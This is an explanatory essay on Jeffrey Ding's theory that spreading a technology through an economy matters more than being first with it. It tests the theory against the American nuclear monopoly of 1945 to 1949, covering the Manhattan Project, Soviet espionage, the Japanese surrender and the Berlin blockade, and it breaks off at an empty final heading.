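# Nuclear weapons and other technologies where being first gave strategic advantage

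## What does diffusion theory say about technology and national power?

A country that has an important technology before its rivals can sometimes use its lead to win battles, deter attack or extract concessions. The standard example is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. Other candidates are wartime radar, codebreaking and quiet Cold War submarines. But many inventions brought no lasting power to the country where they first appeared, and scholars of international relations disagree about how much being first matters in general.

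Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made an influential case that being first with a technology matters much less than governments suppose. He argued in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), that a country becomes the leading economic power by spreading new technology through its own economy more widely than its rivals do. A book version, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, followed in 2024. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean this spread within a country, not the spread of a technology to other countries. It requires people to use the technology well, not merely buy it.

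### Leading sectors

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that nations rise by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. Its main proponents include the political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson. They drew on the economist Walt Rostow, who identified a sequence of leading sectors: cotton textiles; railways and iron; steel, chemicals and electricity; and cars. According to the theory, Britain rose by leading in textiles and steam, and lost its place when Germany and the United States took the lead in chemicals, electricity and steel.

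The mechanism comes from the product life cycle, a model that the economist Raymond Vernon built to explain trade. A firm invents a product, sells it at home until the market is full, and then exports it. Foreign firms learn to make the product themselves, production becomes routine, and the inventor's monopoly profits disappear. Gilpin applied this model to nations. The country that pioneers a new industry collects monopoly profits while the industry is growing fastest, but it has to do so quickly, before other countries imitate it. Modelski and Thompson describe one economy dominating the sector and taking most of the immediate profit, but they grant that the benefits spread more widely in the long run.

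Thompson found a statistical link between output in leading sectors (civilian jet airframes from 1950 to 1990, for instance) and the growth of the leading economies. Ding objects that nobody had properly tested how that output produced the growth. Scholars also disagree about which industries count as leading sectors. Ding compared five major texts and counted fifteen leading sectors across three industrial revolutions, but all five texts agreed on only two, cotton textiles and chemicals.

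### What makes a technology general-purpose

Ding puts a different kind of technology at the centre. A general-purpose technology, in the definition he takes mostly from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg and from Richard Lipsey and colleagues, has three features:

- It offers great scope for continual improvement.
- It is pervasive, which means that many industries use it and that they use it for many different things. A screw passes only half of this test, since nearly every industry uses screws but always to fasten things together.
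- It has strong complementarities with other technologies, so that most of the gain comes from what people change around it.

Ding admits that the scope for improvement is more an observed pattern than a logical requirement. A general-purpose technology could in principle be fully developed when it is introduced, but in practice none is, because so many different users keep finding things to improve.

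Factory electrification shows why the complementarities matter. A nineteenth-century factory ran on one large steam engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove every machine in the building. The first dynamo fit for industrial use appeared in the 1870s; *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dates the generator to 1871. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else saved very little energy. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and engineers could redesign the plant around the work. Unit drive required workers with new skills and power from central stations, which depended on the steam turbine. The big boost to American manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, about five decades after the dynamo, and other industrial countries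 waited even longer.

### Where the two theories part

Leading-sector theorists think most of the benefit comes early. Thompson expected the greatest stimulus to growth while the new industry was expanding fast, and the political scientists Newman and Zysman compare such a revolution to money scattered on the ground, where people pick up the large notes first. Ding argues that the valuable uses of a general-purpose technology come late, after slow changes like the rebuilding of factories to use electricity. He thinks the gap between the great powers widens once the technology has become routine equipment, which is when Modelski and Thompson think a pioneer's advantage fades.

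They also disagree about whether the benefit comes from monopoly or from wide use. No country had a monopoly in electric power. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and their first three-phase alternating-current systems within eight years of one another. But the United States adopted electricity more widely. By 1900 it had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which ranked second, and by 1913 it had more than twice Germany's alternating-current generating capacity. In chemicals, Germany did have a near-monopoly in synthetic dyes, with 90 percent of world production by 1914. Yet in Ding's account the United States eventually gained most from chemistry because it was the first to make chemical engineering an established discipline. He wants analysts to count ordinary engineers, who can fit a technology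 into a brewery or a paper mill, before they count star scientists.

The remaining disagreement is about how many industries share the growth. Leading-sector theorists expect a few new industries to supply it, while Ding expects almost every industry to contribute a little. In the test case of British cotton, output surged after the spinning jenny and the water frame, but Wellisz reports that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity. Ding credits iron machinery and the large pool of mechanics who could install and repair it across many trades.

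Ding credits the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from one kind of factory to another, such as those making sewing machines and bicycles. Although electricity is used to illustrate the theory, in his account it was still in the early stages of its spread at the turn of the century, too late to explain most of how the United States overtook Britain.

Japan in the 1980s is the clearest test because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, so on leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead it stalled in the 1990s, which Ding attributes to its slow adoption of computers across the economy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews, includes an objection from David Kang,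 a specialist on East Asia, that Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy and was unwilling to reform. Ding replies there that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japanese output per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and total output at 71 percent. His reply answers the point about population better than the point about reform. The Japanese case is therefore fairly convincing evidence that leading new industries is not enough, but weaker evidence that slow computerisation was the reason Japan fell short.

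### Can anyone recognise a general-purpose technology in advance?

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University raised a more basic objection in the same roundtable. He finds Ding persuasive about the past, but argues that if people can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, governments cannot use the theory to guide policy. Ding treats AI as the next general-purpose technology, but if green technologies turn out to spread more widely, a country that trained AI engineers will have built the wrong institutions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the same issue in their review.

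Drezner has some support even for past technologies. Ding himself cites a review of eleven lists of general-purpose technologies, which together named 26 innovations. Only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all eleven.

Ding replies that nobody can forecast these technologies perfectly, but researchers can do better than identifying them in hindsight. He cites Sergio Petralia, who takes all the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical classes they fall into. A high count suggests that inventors in many unrelated fields are already finding uses for the technology. Ding also mentions the European Commission's attempt to list "key enabling technologies".

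Patent counts partly answer the objection because they can show how broadly a technology is being used long before productivity figures move. A lag of several decades leaves a government time to act. But patent counts cannot detect a technology before inventors have begun to take it up, and they reveal little about work that a state keeps secret, which is where several of the most important military technologies began.

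Drezner's point also matters when looking for counterexamples. If scholars call a technology "general-purpose" only in hindsight, a defender of the theory can dismiss every case of a country profiting from being first by saying that its technology wasn't general-purpose. The classification has to rest on features that observers could have seen at the time, such as how many industries could use the technology and how much they had to rebuild to benefit from it.

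### How far the theory reaches

Ding limits his theory to economic power transitions, in which one great power sustains faster productivity growth than its rivals and overtakes them. He defines great powers as countries whose economies are both large and efficient, which rules out present-day Switzerland as too small and China during the first industrial revolution as too poor. The countries must also be at the technological frontier, since catching up may work differently from forging ahead, and the period must contain a technological revolution. His book examines how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made Britain the economic leader. Speaking to ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, he said that he does not offer it as a full explanation of why Britain became a great power.

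Ding's theory links technology to military power indirectly, through productivity. He relies on historians such as Paul Kennedy, who found that shifts in productive strength came before shifts in military strength and that the side with the greatest material resources won the major great-power wars. Ding does not deny that technology can also affect military power directly. In an interview published as *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), where "GPTs" means general-purpose technologies, he says that technology will affect the military realm too, and that he is "most focused on economic power" because a state can convert it into other kinds of power.

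That is a reasonable assumption over decades, but over shorter periods a country can be strong in one kind of power and weak in the other, as the Soviet Union was. In the interview, Ding describes it as good at mission-oriented breakthroughs such as Sputnik but bad at computerising its economy, and he links that weakness to its stagnation and eventual collapse. Yet it was a military superpower for some forty years before that.

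The atomic bomb therefore does not refute Ding's theory. Nobody claims that the United States became the most productive economy in the world by building it. A true refutation would be a frontier economy that won a lasting productivity lead from a monopoly in one narrow industry, without spreading anything much through the rest. What the bomb may do is mark the place where the theory stops, because it puts technology to military use directly, without waiting for productivity to rise. (A separate, military version of the theory deals with armed forces.)

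### Lead time, conversion time and what a counterexample needs

Being first gives a strategic advantage when the time between having a technology and getting a strategic result from it (conversion time) is shorter than the time before a rival has an equivalent or an effective countermeasure (lead time). A countermeasure is a device or a change of practice that cancels the technology's effect without copying it.

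With electricity, the inventor's head start was far too short to last through the time needed to turn the technology into national power. If the gap between countries' first power stations is a rough measure, the lead was three years at most, while conversion took about fifty. Germany had a long lead in dyes and benefited quickly, but the industry was too small a part of the economy to lift the rest, so the size of the potential gain matters too.

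Ding considers inventions that bring gains quickly, such as the cotton gin and the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser. Each did one job and didn't require decades of rebuilding. He sets them aside as sources of difference between great powers because every country at the frontier can easily adopt them, so all end up with similar gains. That reasoning is sensible for fertiliser, but it assumes that rivals can get the technology. The assumption may fail for a weapon that works as soon as it is ready, if secrecy, scarce materials or technical difficulty keep others from having it for years.

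"Being first" can also mean several different things. First invention means being the first to discover a technology or build a working version. First fielding means being the first to have it in use at a scale that affects a conflict. A monopoly lasts only while nobody else has the technology. A country can invent a device that an enemy fields first, or hold a monopoly on a weapon but have too few to matter. If a country invented a technology second but fielded it first and won, the case supports Ding's general outlook, because the outcome depended on use rather than invention.

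A convincing counterexample to the broader idea that being first hardly matters would need a concrete result, such as a battle won, a shipping route kept open or a concession from a rival, that came before the lead ran out. The result would also have to depend on the rival's lack of the technology, so that the same country, with the same factories and trained crews, would probably have failed if both sides had been equally equipped. This last condition is the hardest to show, because the countries that got there first were often richer and might have won anyway. They may even have been first because they already had the broad base of engineers that Ding puts at the centre of his theory, in which case the head start would be partly a product of diffusion.

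## How did the American nuclear monopoly arise, and why did it last only four years?

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. The bomb became useful far sooner than electricity had, because using it required almost no one outside the project to change anything.

### One project and two kinds of fuel

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction has to grow out of control before the heat blows the material apart. Natural uranium won't do this because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb can use, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

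The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme under General Leslie Groves, got round this in two ways. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee it separated the uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so the plants had to sort them by a tiny difference in mass, which took enormous buildings and many workers. At Hanford in Washington State it ran natural uranium in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists could extract it far more easily.

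Plutonium was cheaper to produce than uranium-235, but a plutonium bomb was harder to design. A uranium bomb could work by firing one piece of the metal into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium would start its chain reaction too early in such a bomb and fizzle, so the Los Alamos laboratory had to develop implosion, which uses shaped explosive charges to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. The Americans pursued both routes at the same time and dropped one bomb of each type, three days apart.

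By the end of August 1945 the programme had spent $1.83 billion, about 0.75 percent of one year's American output, or nine days of war spending. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but turnover was so high that about half a million worked on it at some point. Two-thirds of both the money and the labour went into construction. Oak Ridge accounted for 60 percent of the cost and Hanford for 20 percent, while Los Alamos and the rest of the research together accounted for 8 percent.

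In Ord's breakdown, adapting the bombers and training their crews took only 4 percent of the budget. This work was the equivalent of rebuilding every factory around the electric motor, and the Air Force finished it before the bombs were ready. A single organisation with a single customer could do the whole job, provided the economy around it could supply the steel, electricity and builders.

### Why the Americans got there first

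All five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop a bomb, and for a while the United States was not ahead. Physicists in Britain were the first to show that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. The British sent these findings to Washington in the MAUD report in 1941, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Once Washington committed to the project, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

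No other country came close to the scale of the American project. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, says the whole German project probably involved about 1,000 people (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). German physicists also mismeasured graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor, so they had to depend on scarce heavy water from Norway.

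The United States did not make the first discoveries, but it was the first to field the bomb because it could afford to build plants that cost far more than expected. The MAUD report estimated that a uranium-235 plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that. Ord also credits a large network of well-funded universities and the Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. Universities and heavy industry are much of what Ding means by a broad base, so his theory does help explain why the United States got the bomb first.

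### How large was the jump?

The Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, weighed 4,672 kilograms according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024), and Ord gives its yield as about 21 kilotons, the energy of 21,000 tons of TNT. The bomb therefore released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT would have. Katja Grace (2015) uses the same figure in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* and points out that, as of 1940, nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT.

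*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, from Grace's research group AI Impacts, estimates how many years of ordinary progress the jump represented. It starts from gunpowder and goes up to hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive by weight before 1945. If explosives had kept improving by a constant percentage each year, they would have taken about 7,000 years to reach Fat Man. The exact number is unreliable because the trend runs through very few points, but a straight-line trend or one that leaves out early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. The method also understates the jump slightly, because it counts the whole weight of the bomb but only the filling of the older explosives.

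Comparing bombs by energy also overstates Fat Man's advantage. The area a blast flattens grows only as about the two-thirds power of its energy, so 4,500 separate loads of TNT would have wrecked much more of a city than one Fat Man did. By that rule of thumb, one aircraft carrying Fat Man could still flatten as much area as roughly 270 conventional bombs of the same weight, before counting fire and radiation.

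Early atomic bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, while making one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the cost of the whole project included. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the casing and fuse, but they suggest that the bomb's advantage to the United States was its concentrated explosive power rather than a lower cost.

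The source of the bomb's power also affected how long the lead lasted. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, and the best are only a few times more powerful than the worst. Fission releases the far greater energy inside the nucleus. A rival could not reach the bomb by gradually improving TNT, so it had to build the same kind of industry.

### How long did the Americans expect to have?

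The Soviet Union first tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test and earlier than almost every official forecast.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin recounts three different estimates Groves gave in 1945 of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September, Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November, he told the Senate that a Soviet project in complete secrecy would take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter".

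Groves thought little of Soviet industry. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, he wrote in 1948 that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the Americans had sent them the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He was also confident because he had secretly been buying up the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, which the Americans and British had set up.

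On 3 December 1945, Groves wrote to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, that the Trust controlled 97 percent of uranium output from countries that were already producing. The figure is usually quoted without that limit. Looking ten years or more ahead, and counting poor ores that a government might mine without regard to cost, Groves gave the Trust's countries only 35 percent and divided the rest between Russia and Argentina. He wrote that Russian ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He treated that possibility as remote, but Stalin did disregard the costs.

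Physicists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the war gave shorter estimates. Leo Szilard told Congress it might take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Not all physicists did better, though. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this had been a bad guess.

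The Central Intelligence Agency's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 the agency's analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, a research institute, found the same estimate in a paper dated 20 September. By then an American aircraft had collected fallout from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test three days after the paper's date.

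The agency had evidence that should have changed its mind. In 1947 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the analysts worked out that the shipments were enough for 60 tons of metal a month. But their prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviets did not have that much uranium. The analysts believed the surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme must be going badly.

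### What shortened the monopoly?

The Soviet Union built a bomb sooner than forecast, but its crash programme, which Stalin ordered straight after Hiroshima, took slightly longer than the American one. By Gordin's count, the Americans had taken about three and a half years, without knowing whether a bomb could work. This suggests that the monopoly lasted only four years because that is about how long a determined great power needs to build the industry to make a bomb. The help the Soviets had may only have offset their ruined economy and shortage of uranium.

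Espionage is the most famous reason the monopoly was so short. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed on information from the same laboratory, and in 2019 historians named a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). The first Soviet bomb yielded about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to Fat Man, the American implosion bomb.

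Secrets that spies passed earlier may have mattered as much. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with the uranium mixed evenly through the moderator, the material that slows neutrons, and calculated that these would not run on natural uranium. In March 1943 they learned from spies that British and American reactors would, and that such reactors would make plutonium for a bomb. They then worked out how to arrange the uranium almost at once.

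Historians' estimates of the time that spying saved are fairly close to one another:

- David Holloway thinks it saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Burr, citing Holloway's book, writes "a year or two".
- Richard Rhodes, another historian of the bomb, says two years. Ord, who reports this figure, describes one to two as the common range.
- Gordin grants that Fuchs saved the Soviets time but argues that none of the spies' data was crucial, according to a review of his book *Red Cloud at Dawn* in the Jackson Free Press, a Mississippi newspaper.

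Rhodes estimates that espionage saved the Soviets two years, mainly because they learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than in August 1945, when the Americans published the idea. But the Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943 and, by Holloway's calculation, no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945. Learning about plutonium two years earlier can't have saved such a small project two years of building factories. Gordin also argues that uranium and heavy industry held the Soviets up more than physics did, and having a bomb design did not give them plutonium. An estimate of about one year is therefore easier to defend. Even if espionage saved two years, the monopoly would have ended in 1951 without it, well before the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb, so spying cannot account for the CIA's whole error.

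The Americans also published a good deal themselves. The Smyth Report, an official history that Groves commissioned, came out on 12 August 1945 and described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, though not implosion. Gordin thinks American publications, above all this one, helped the Soviets most. Ord thinks it told them little that their spies had not, with one exception. Censors cut a sentence from the second edition about reactor poisoning, in which fission products suppress the chain reaction, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions line by line realized that the problem was important. Gordin and Ord may disagree because the two sources reached different readers. Only a few senior scientists saw the stolen papers, whereas any engineer could have the published book.

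The most valuable secret was that a bomb was possible, and no security measure could have protected it once the United States used one in war. Until Hiroshima, in August 1945, a government that wanted a bomb had to risk a fortune on something that might never work. In 1941 the Soviets received a summary of the MAUD report and did nothing with it, partly because the Germans were driving on Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap.

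The Soviets were short of uranium at first and had hardly looked for ore at home, but the shortage did not last. In Germany in 1945 they found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought saved a year on their first experimental reactor. That year may overlap with the year or two attributed to espionage, so the two savings can't simply be added. In 1946 they discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in their occupation zone. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

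The Soviets also took about 200 German specialists. According to the newspaper review, Gordin thinks the Soviets were too suspicious to make much use of them. That may be right for bomb design, but uranium production was holding up the rest of the Soviet project, and Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project, helped to run the plant that supplied the Soviet reactors. In 1949 he received the highest Soviet honour.

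None of this would have been enough if Stalin had not made the bomb a priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Gordin thinks Groves and the others overlooked Stalin's role. They judged what the Soviet economy could manage under normal circumstances, but Stalin could take labour and machinery from a hungry population without its consent.

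Knowing how to build a bomb was not enough to produce one quickly. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, so Britain needed no spies, but it did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, was shorter, though its length depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in late 1952, and the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device nine months later, in August 1953, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes. But most of the energy in that Soviet test came from fission. Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* presents evidence that the Soviets first tested a true two-stage weapon, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage, in late 1955. By that definition,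 the lead was about three years.

The stricter definition is the better measure of a military lead because only the two-stage design let yields keep growing. By Grace's figures, the best nuclear explosives were 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight in 1945 and five million times as powerful by 1960. Even so, the Americans had only nine months before a rival was at least testing fusion. By then the Soviets already had reactors, laboratories and trained weapon designers, so they did not have to start from scratch as they had in 1945.

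Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers:

| Country | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

France developed a fission bomb four years before China but a fusion bomb a year after China, so a clear lead in one generation of nuclear weapons did not guarantee a lead in the next.

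## What did the United States gain from its nuclear monopoly?

The United States has used atomic bombs in war twice, both times against Japan, which surrendered within a week of the second. If the bombs caused the surrender, they gave the United States a major strategic gain within days of their first use. Historians still dispute whether they did, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the three days between the two bombings.

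### Did the bombs make Japan surrender?

The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan late on 8 August and within hours invaded Japanese-occupied Manchuria, in north-east China. The second bomb hit Nagasaki on the morning of 9 August, while Japan's six-man war council was meeting in Tokyo. The council split three to three over how many conditions to attach to a surrender. Emperor Hirohito sided with those whose only condition was keeping the throne, and announced the surrender on 15 August.

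The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack did more than the atomic bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. Japanese leaders had been hoping that Moscow, still neutral, would broker better terms, and the invasion ended that hope. American firebombing had also already burned out more than sixty Japanese cities without producing a surrender, so the destruction of a city was not new to them.

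Another historian, Sadao Asada, gives the bombs more weight. He points out that Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet declaration, that the war had to end. Hirohito's statements support both sides. He mentioned a cruel new bomb in his broadcast to the nation, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb.

A third view is that neither was necessary. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's 1946 Pacific report, in *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered by November 1945 without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. This was a guess about events that never happened, by an organisation set up to measure what conventional bombing had achieved.

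The two shocks came too close together for anyone to separate their effects cleanly. The bombs probably shortened the war by weeks or months, which saved many lives among the Allies and in the countries Japan occupied. Japan had already lost its navy and most of its trade, so the bombs did not decide who would win.

Holloway concludes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Truman dropped the bombs mainly to force Japan to surrender, but also expected them to help him deal with Stalin. Stalin saw the bombings as a move against the Soviet Union. A few days after the surrender, Truman refused Stalin's request to occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, Japan's second-largest island, and Stalin called off the landing he had planned there. It is hard to say how much the bomb had to do with it.

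### Did the monopoly make Stalin give way?

*Militarized Compellent Threats* recounts that in 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop someone from acting, from compellent threats, which are meant to make someone change what they are already doing, for example by giving up territory. A powerful weapon can also reassure allies who fear attack. The American nuclear monopoly had different results in each of these roles and was least effective for compulsion.

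American diplomats hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise over the postwar settlement, but the Soviets were stubborn when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. According to Holloway, Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". Over the next three years, while the United States had the only atomic bombs, communist governments loyal to Moscow took control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

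Iran is the main possible exception. Soviet troops stayed there past the agreed deadline in 1946 and then left. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but nobody has found one in the records. Truman made no explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union in these years. Owning the bomb did not move Stalin out of Eastern Europe, but the record can't show what an explicit threat would have done.

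Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, was more willing to hint at using nuclear weapons. His administration signaled that it might use them to end the Korean War, and he later claimed that this had produced the armistice of July 1953. Holloway disagrees, based on his reading of the Russian archives, and thinks Stalin's death that March was the key event.

A few episodes cannot settle whether nuclear threats compel other states, so political scientists have studied many more cases. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) collected compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, gives the number as 210. Because the data start long before 1945, Sechser and Fuhrmann could compare nuclear states with many non-nuclear ones. They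 found that nuclear states were no more likely to get what they demanded, even after accounting for the possibility that nuclear states enter different kinds of disputes.

They explain this by arguing that, to make a demand credible, a weapon should either help the challenger seize what it wants or let it punish the target with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither, since they wreck the territory in dispute and using them would do the attacker great political damage. This fits Eastern Europe well, because the Red Army was already in Poland and bombing Moscow would not have put another country's army there.

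Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons in the same issue of the journal. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, he examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail. He explains this by describing a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Each side raises the danger of war until one backs down, and the side that would suffer less in a war can accept more risk. Kroenig wrote on the Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that his finding also held in a sample of all states, and he criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's study as careless.

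Both findings could be true because they concern different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether a state with nuclear weapons can extract more by threats than a state without them. Kroenig asks whether a larger arsenal helps once both sides are armed, and in his data a state can win a crisis by refusing to give in. His main sample includes only cases where both sides had nuclear weapons, so it leaves out the American monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's question is closer to the situation of 1945 to 1949, although very few of their cases come from those years.

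The results also depend on how scholars classify each crisis. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, which reviews Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley questions how they decide which state is the "challenger", citing the Cuban missile crisis. One can describe the United States in 1962 as compelling the Soviets to remove missiles, or as resisting a Soviet attempt to change the balance.

A harder problem is that weaker states may give way before a crisis begins, leaving nothing to count. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have neglected this. A state that sees a confrontation coming will usually stay out unless it cares enough to stand firm. The opponents left in the data are therefore well matched, and their weapons don't predict who will win. If the bomb deterred Stalin from making a demand in 1946, no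 dataset would include that success. This is a good reason not to conclude from the statistics that nuclear weapons have no coercive effect, but it is not evidence that the monopoly had one.

### Berlin and the defence of Western Europe

The closest thing to a direct test of the monopoly came in Berlin. The wartime allies had divided the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. On 24 June 1948, after the Western powers announced a new currency for their zones, the Soviets cut the last rail and barge traffic to West Berlin. Truman supplied West Berlin by air, and in July he sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain.

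These B-29s could not carry atomic bombs. Only a few aircraft had the necessary modifications, and none of them went. Truman also refused to hand the bombs over to the Air Force, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Carl Spaatz, who had just retired as head of the Air Force, wrote about the deployment in *Newsweek* as if the aircraft had atomic bombs. The first unit that could deliver atomic bombs reached Britain in July 1949, two months after the blockade ended.

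Stalin kept the blockade going for about ten months after the bombers arrived, so if they were meant to make him lift it, they failed. The airlift defeated the blockade by delivering some 2.5 million tons of supplies. It is more plausible that the bomb deterred the Soviets from attacking the airlift. Sebastian Cox, a historian writing in the Royal Air Force's journal, notes that the Soviets could not stop the flights without an act of war, and that they expected the airlift to fail anyway. They never shot at the transport planes. Fear of American bombs may have been part of the reason, but the Soviet Union was still recovering from the German invasion and had other reasons to avoid a war.

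The same uncertainty applies to the larger claim that the monopoly kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, since an attack prevented by deterrence leaves little evidence. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious, but he also finds that few people on either side expected another world war soon.

Even a large nuclear advantage did not deter Stalin from backing the Korean War. In January 1950, when he agreed to support a North Korean attack on the South, the United States had well over a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had plutonium for about three. In Holloway's account, the communist victory in China mattered more to Stalin's decision than the Soviet bomb did. The United States had not firmly promised to protect South Korea, so we can infer less from the attack about how Stalin would have treated Western Europe.

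The evidence is strongest that the monopoly helped reassure American allies. The Soviet Union kept more than a million troops in eastern Germany, while Britain and the United States had sent most of their soldiers home. The U.S. European Command's *History of Bombers in Europe* describes the B-29s as a way to reassure Western Europe during the years it would take to rebuild its armies. The bombers had no atomic bombs, but this mattered less for reassurance as long as the allies believed that the United States would use atomic bombs in a war. Holloway credits the bomb with giving American leaders the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

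NATO was a lasting gain, and the United States secured it four months before the first Soviet test. The alliance did not need the monopoly to survive, but keeping the alliance credible became more expensive after the monopoly ended. American defence spending tripled between 1950 and 1953. Much of that went on the war in Korea, so the loss of the monopoly does not explain the whole increase.

The bomb also made Stalin determined not to look intimidated, and so less willing to compromise. Holloway thinks it left postwar relations worse than they would otherwise have been.

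### How many bombs were there?

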